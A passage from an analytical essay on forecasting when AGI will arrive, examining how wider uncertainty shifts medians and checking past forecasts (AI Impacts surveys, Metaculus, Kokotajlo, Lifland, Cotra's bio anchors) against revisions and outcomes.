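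A forecaster might start by spreading the probability of AGI's arrival evenly over years 25 to 35, then decide that this is too confident and move 40% of the probability to the first 25 years, also spread evenly. The entropy rises from 3.3 to 4.8 bits. The chance of AGI within 25 years is now 40%, and at 6% a year after that, the remaining 10% needed to reach the median takes another 1.67 years. The median therefore falls from 30 years to 26.7, and the chance of AGI within ten years rises from zero to 16%.

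By Humbali's reasoning, the extra entropy should also have brought the forecast closer to the view of somebody less confident. Suppose a colleague spreads the probability of AGI's arrival evenly over years 25 to 60, which gives an entropy of 5.1 bits. The gap between the two entropies has shrunk from 1.8 bits to 0.3, but the forecasts are now further apart. Turning the old forecast into the colleague's would mean moving its probability by an average of 12.5 years, and for the new forecast the average is 19.5. One reader pointed out that a forecast can gain entropy by spreading over dates that a less confident person thinks are impossible, and so end up disagreeing with that person more.

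Finnveden's suggestion needs some care when applied to Cotra's figures, which Astral Codex Ten reports as a 10% chance of AGI by 2031 and 50% by 2052. If the probability is even within each stretch, that is about 0.9% a year for the eleven years from 2021 and 1.9% a year for the next twenty-one. Spreading the 50% evenly over all 32 years raises the chance of AGI by 2031 to 17% and raises the entropy slightly, but the median stays at 2052 because the total by that date is still 50%. To make the median earlier, the forecaster must also move some probability to before 2052 from the years just after it, which were near the peak too.

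### When broader does mean later

All these results follow from one rule. The median moves later if and only if the new forecast puts less than a 50% chance on AGI arriving by the old median, which means more probability has to move from before that date to after it than in the other direction. Rearranging probability within either side doesn't change the median, however much entropy it adds.

Widening a distribution moves its median later when the forecaster's uncertainty is plus or minus some number of years and the forecast is so near that the distribution has to be cut off at the present. The median also moves later when the forecaster mixes in a fallback distribution with a later median, or keeps the most likely date and adds a long tail of delays. It always moves later if a single number sets both the date and the spread. For instance, doubling the length of a uniform distribution that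 starts today doubles the median wait and adds one bit of entropy, as does doubling the mean of an exponential distribution.

Humbali, in Yudkowsky's dialogue, seems to be thinking of forecasts like these when he argues that an earlier median means lower entropy. He would be correct if everyone's forecast were an even spread starting today. But his argument ignores how forecasters spread the probability after the median, which can reverse the result. Starting in 2021, an even spread over 58 years has a median at the end of 2049 and an entropy of 5.9 bits. A forecast with half the probability spread evenly over the first 14 years and the other half spread evenly over the next 186 has a median at the end of 2034 and an entropy of 6.7 bits.

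People's forecasts also make breadth and lateness look more closely connected than they are. Ord's distribution in his Forethought essay is close to Kokotajlo's with the waiting times tripled, so it is both later and broader. Most of the extra breadth comes from Ord's longer expected wait, because being wrong by a factor of four covers more years when the wait is longer. Someone who saw only that the broader forecast was also the later one could easily conclude that its breadth made it later.

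### Why the chance of an early date and of a long wait can both rise

In the lognormal example, the narrow forecast gives a 98% chance that the wait will be between 5 and 50 years, and the wider one gives 66%. The 32-point difference is split roughly equally between waits under 5 years and waits over 50. Probabilities must total 100%, so a forecaster who becomes less confident in the middle range has to assign more probability to dates before it, after it, or both.

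This helps explain why people with the same forecast can appear to disagree. Ord notes that people who worry about AI tend to say it could transform the world within a few years, and more cautious people tend to reply that ten or twenty years is more likely. He agrees with both, as would anyone with the wider lognormal forecast, which gives an 18% chance of AGI within five years and a 23% chance of its arriving between ten and twenty. A commenter on the Forethought essay reported often hearing people, including good reasoners, treat the median as the whole estimate. Someone who did that with this forecast would plan only for year 15.

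However, the near-term chance rises only if the forecaster started with less probability on the near years than the new forecast gives them. Ines gives AGI a 25% chance by the end of 2031, and Oskar gives 12.5%, so when she puts 20% weight on his forecast, her chance falls to 22.5%. The chance rises most for people who expect AGI in a few decades and are fairly sure of it. Somebody with a median of 30 years and a spread of 0.5 gives AGI a 0.02% chance of arriving within five years. With the same median and a spread of 1.2, the chance is 6.8%. If that person followed Humbali's advice to be less certain and kept their median, they would have much more reason to prepare for AGI soon.

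*The Basic Argument for AI Safety* uses uncertainty in this way. It argues that nobody can be confident that artificial superintelligence is more than a decade away, and that reasonable uncertainty should leave at least a 1% chance of it within five years. Under the lognormal formula with a median of 30 years, a spread of 0.77 is enough to give that 1% chance, and the 80% interval then runs from 11 to 80 years. Many people who expect a wait of about 30 years would accept an interval that wide.

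A critic of the essay replied that superintelligence could arrive in any of many decades, so a reasonable prior gives each decade, including this one, a very small probability. This is also an appeal to ignorance, and it too yields a broad forecast, but the breadth comes from assuming distant decades are as likely as near ones. An even distribution must cover more than 500 years to put the chance of arrival within five years below 1%, and its median is then more than 250 years away.

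## How wide forecasts of AGI have fared

Nobody can yet score forecasts of when AGI will arrive, and if it arrives late, a distribution as broad as Cotra's will stay unscored for decades. Until then, we can check forecasters' original forecasts against their later revisions, and look at how many of the same people did on shorter-range questions whose outcomes are now known.

### What revisions reveal

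A coherent forecaster can expect to change their mind, but the changes they expect must average out to zero. Suppose Oskar gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by the end of 2036. He expects important news next year, with a one in four chance that it raises his figure to 40% and a three in four chance that it lowers it to 20%. The average of those future figures, weighted by their chances, is 0.25 × 40% + 0.75 × 20% = 25%, the same as his current figure. If he expected an average of 30%, he would already have a reason to say 30% today.

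If Oskar nevertheless revises his forecast in the same direction year after year, the earlier forecast was probably flawed. A wide distribution allows for large revisions in either direction, but it doesn't explain why they all go the same way. He may have centered the distribution on the wrong dates, or he may be revising too little each time he gets new evidence.

However, a few revisions prove little. Suppose each year has a 10% chance of bringing a breakthrough, and each year without one lowers Oskar's figure slightly. In the first year, a breakthrough would raise his figure from 25% to 52%, and a year without one would lower it to 22%, so the average is still 25%. The chance of four straight years without a breakthrough is 66%, so he should expect four downward revisions in a row.

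The size of a forecaster's revisions is more informative than their number. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by some date, the chance that this probability ever rises to 50% is at most 20%. This is because AGI arrives by that date in half of the cases where the probability reaches 50%, and those arrivals can't exceed 10% of all cases. In general, the chance that a probability of p ever rises to q is at most p/q.

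Every series of forecasts so far also comes from years in which AGI did not arrive. Each such year slightly lowers the probability of AGI by any fixed date (Oskar's 25% falls to 23% if 2027 passes without AGI and he learns nothing else), so forecasts should have moved slightly later on average. A long drift toward earlier dates is therefore somewhat more suspicious than an equal drift toward later ones.

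In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, wrote that its uncertainty about when AI will automate coding should shrink on average over time, "or else we're messing something up". But it could easily grow if the date seemed to be moving further away, because the probability would be spread over more years.

### Surveys and a forecasting site

Since 2016 Katja Grace's group, AI Impacts, has asked AI researchers when machines will outperform people at every task. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, gives the median answers, including those from the latest survey, which the group ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

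| Survey | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 2042 |

The expected wait fell from 45 years to 18 in eight years. There were only three revisions, and if each were equally likely to go either way, all three would go in the same direction a quarter of the time. The twelve-year shift between 2022 and 2023 is harder to attribute to chance, but it came just after the release of ChatGPT, when many other forecasters shortened their timelines for the same reason, so it adds little independent evidence to their revisions.

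The surveys also don't follow the same people over time, so the median can move without anybody changing their mind. The latest has 1,580 usable answers from almost 20,000 invitations, and researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented because they now publish less.

The wording of the question moves the 50% date even further. In the latest AI Impacts survey, the 50% date for every occupation being fully automatable was 2098, which is 56 years later than the date for every task. That gap is nearly three times the total revision since 2016, and the researchers who ran the survey don't know why it is so large. Both dates have been getting earlier. The date for occupations was 2164 in the 2022 survey and 2116 in the 2023 survey.

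Metaculus has two questions about AGI. The easier one is *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (Anthony, 2020), and the harder one is *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (Metaculus, 2020). The harder one requires a single system that can, among other things, reliably pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio. A market of the same name on the betting site Manifold copies these criteria. The table shows the middle 50% of each forecast, which is narrower than the 80% intervals used elsewhere.

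| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | December 2026 (September 2025 to October 2029) | |
| February 2025 | | April 2030 (October 2026 to April 2038) |
| July 2025 | May 2027 (December 2025 to May 2030) | |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 (October 2028 to June 2045) |
| 2026 | September 2027 (September 2026 to November 2029) | November 2030 (March 2028 to October 2036) |

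The long fall in Metaculus's expected wait ended in 2025. In the ten months after December 2024, the median for weakly general AI moved ten months later, so the expected wait hardly changed. The median for general AI moved three years later in eight months, then most of the way back. The 2026 figures are also unstable, and on 26 July the medians were August 2028 for weakly general AI and October 2032 for general AI. The test allows such movements in both directions. All the later medians for general AI fall within the February 2025 range.

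Some of the dates forecast on Metaculus have already passed. When the Manifold market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* opened, the Metaculus median for weakly general AI was 18 October 2025. In July 2025 Metaculus forecasters still gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 28 December. The question's criteria were not met by either date, and it remained open in 2026. One trader who bet against the market pointed to the requirements that a single unified system do everything and that it cope with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. A forecaster could therefore be right about AI progress but wrong about the date because no developer worked on the game.

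### Two forecasters with long records

Individual forecasters suit this test better than groups whose members change. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists Kokotajlo's past median dates for AGI, as he defines it, and those of Eli Lifland, another of the scenario's authors. Kokotajlo's two earliest medians are reconstructed from probabilities he gave for 2040. The last row applies the shift of about a year and a half reported in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

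| | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | |
| November 2020 | 2030 | |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | end of 2030 | start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | mid-2029 | mid-2033 |

Lifland's median date for AGI moved 29 years earlier between 2021 and April 2025, with no revision toward a later date. In 2021 he gave a little more than a 10% chance of AGI by 2036, and by the end of 2024 he gave more than 50%. A calibrated forecaster's probability should rise that much only about one time in five. He explains that in 2021 he discounted short timelines because he thought people who work on AI safety were biased toward them. This made his forecast later, but the evidence that followed favored earlier dates.

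Lifland later made a similar adjustment that worked better. In April 2025 the group's model gave a median of December 2028 for a superhuman coder. He moved his own median to 2030 because the model might contain mistakes he didn't know about, and he now thinks 2030 looks closer to the truth. He still adjusts for unknown mistakes, but by less, because the group has tested its new model more thoroughly.

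Since November 2020, Kokotajlo's median has stayed between 2027 and the end of 2030, moving both earlier and later. He therefore passes the test more easily than Lifland. But someone who ignored all evidence would also pass, so a steady forecast deserves credit only if the forecaster would have changed it for good reason. The April 2026 update suggests that Kokotajlo would. He and Lifland moved their dates earlier partly because they now thought the length of software tasks AI can handle was doubling about every four months rather than every five and a half.

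In August 2026 the AI Futures Project again reported slightly earlier dates. Its newest figures are hard to compare with older ones because it now forecasts what would happen if AI progressed as fast as is technically feasible, without government intervention. Kokotajlo became more confident because three methods of extrapolation gave similar dates. Brendan Halstead, the third author, thought the model's output was too confident. The model gave a 70% chance that by January 2030 a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI ones, and nearly 90% that this would be true by January 2035. He lowered these to 60% and 80% because he expects unknown factors to make the date later. Humbali draws the same conclusion, which is more reasonable for a date this close to the present.

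### Forecasts that have come due

The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from AI experts and superforecasters, concluded in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. One example is METR's measure of the longest tasks AI systems can complete, based on how long the tasks take skilled humans. In April 2026, the best system could complete tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% reliability. The Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median predictions for the end of the year of 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 hours from superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a model that reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

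The experts' median forecast for when AI will complete an eight-hour task is 2030. Their median for the end of 2026 is 3.4 hours, which implies that task length will double about every three years. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that it has recently doubled every four months or slightly more. The two medians come from separate questions, so any given expert may not hold both views, but it's still hard to see what would slow the trend so abruptly.

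Forecasters missed by more on the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2022 the institute asked 80 experts and 89 superforecasters for predictions on many subjects. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025). A calibrated forecaster who answers enough questions will occasionally see a 2.3% event happen, and people publicise such events more than unsurprising ones. But here the superforecasters, whose general record is better, were further off than the experts, as they were in Todd's comparison.

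Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that the statistician Nate Silver said AI would match the best human forecasters in 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen said 1 to 2. In July 2026, less than a year after describing this disagreement, the institute announced that AI agents had probably matched skilled forecasters on its benchmark, far earlier than Silver's range. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with a company that builds such agents, cautions that their good results in public tournaments are more like exhibition matches than strict comparisons.

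People who expected very fast progress erred in the other direction. The AI Futures Project estimates that events have moved at 70–90% of the speed in *AI 2027*. Its scenario also had the Chinese government consolidating the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which doesn't seem to have happened. These errors are small next to the 2.3%, though a scenario gives no range to check the outcome against.

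Most of these comparisons use a median or a single probability, but checking whether a forecaster's ranges were wide enough requires a complete distribution. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) come closest to such a check in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. They found that about half of the total variation in the panel's forecasts comes from each expert's own uncertainty and the other half from disagreement between experts. If they measured variation as variance, the typical expert's distribution would have to be about 40% wider to match the spread of the panel's combined distribution.

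The same panel's forecast for AGI is much later than Metaculus's. The institute's definition requires a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert thinks there is an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If they do, the median expert puts the chance that this happens by 2039 at 25%, by 2050 at 50% and by 2065 at 75%. Multiplying by 80% gives unconditional chances of 20%, 40% and 60%, which puts the median in the late 2050s.

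### Cotra's distribution after six years

The table compares Cotra's 2020 forecast, whose 80% interval began in 2031, with current medians, assuming that she spread her probability evenly between 2031 and 2052. The last column applies the p/q limit to the rise from her probability to 50%.

| Source of the median | Median | Cotra's probability by then | Largest chance of such a rise |
|---|---|---|---|
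| Metaculus, general AI, 2026 | 2030 | just under 10% | 20% |
| Alexander, 2026 | 2034 | 16% | 31% |
| AI Impacts, 2024 survey | 2042 | 31% | 62% |

Cotra's interval contains the last two medians and narrowly misses the first. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median in the late 2050s, slightly later than hers. The comparison is rough because these sources all use different thresholds and Cotra was forecasting transformative AI. Her distribution still looks too late to people who follow the forecasters with the earliest dates, and about right to the median panellist.

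Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* sides with the forecasters who expected AGI sooner. He credits Cotra with predicting that computing power would drive progress, but judges her median about twenty years too late. He also notes that she gave less than a 10% chance to AGI arriving as early as today's median forecast.

Alexander attributes revisions of that size mainly to a specific mistake rather than bad luck. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, and the later estimate he cites is 200%. Because of this and smaller errors, she and Davidson, in a 2023 model, expected effective computation to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Growth of twelve orders of magnitude takes about 22 years at the expected rate and about 12 at the higher one. When the analyst John Crox put the newer figures into Davidson's model, its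 median moved from 2043 to 2030.

The six anchors allowed for error in the amount of computation needed. But at Cotra's growth rate, a tenfold error there moves the date by less than two years, while a mistaken growth rate shifts every date in the forecast. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research had pointed out that her model was overconfident because it used single values for such rates instead of distributions. Cotra had also based her estimate of the rate of progress mainly on one paper about image recognition. She assumed slower progress than the paper reported because she thought that progress on narrow benchmarks might overstate progress toward transformative AI. She acknowledged that she had spent the least time on this input and that others might adjust it the opposite way.

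Karnofsky adjusted in the same direction when he used the report. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he writes that he would be mildly surprised if transformative AI hadn't arrived by 2060. He would normally turn that into a probability of 60–65%, but here he lowers it to 50% because of the burden of proof, which he also cited in his reply to Yudkowsky.

Karnofsky used the width of Cotra's forecast to judge which opinions were defensible. He put the chance by 2036 at 10% or more and could sympathise with somebody who said 40–50%, but not with anybody who went above 50%. Alexander, whose median is 2034, now puts the chance above 50%, as do Lifland and the Metaculus forecasters. Although Karnofsky's forecast was broad, he was too sure which other forecasts were reasonable.

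Other readers seem to have remembered only the median. In December 2025, Yudkowsky wrote in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that Open Philanthropy and much of effective altruism had reached bad timelines by invalid reasoning and let them control funding. Much of the argument that followed was about 2050, the median in Cotra's forecast. One critic compared the forecast with a life table, in which a 52-year-old American woman in 1990 could expect to live about thirty more years but had a 5% chance of dying by 67. The critic said nobody would treat that as a doctrine that she would die in 2020. Another participant recalled changing the inputs in Cotra's spreadsheet and getting a median of about 2030, so at least one reader had used the model and ignored its headline date.

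A reply to the same post argued that Cotra's timelines haven't obviously aged worse than Yudkowsky's. The two are hard to compare because Yudkowsky never gave a median. Alexander thinks Yudkowsky was basically right that AGI would come before the 2050s, either because deep learning paid off quickly or because somebody found a better method first. No better method has appeared so far, and Alexander's verdict depends on today's forecasts being better than those of 2020. If AGI arrives in 2045, Cotra's median will have been seven years too late and Kokotajlo's about fifteen years too early. One critic thought it would be very unfair to call people who believed in 2050 fools if AGI came after 2037. On the same even spread, Cotra gave AGI about a 21% chance of arriving by 2037.
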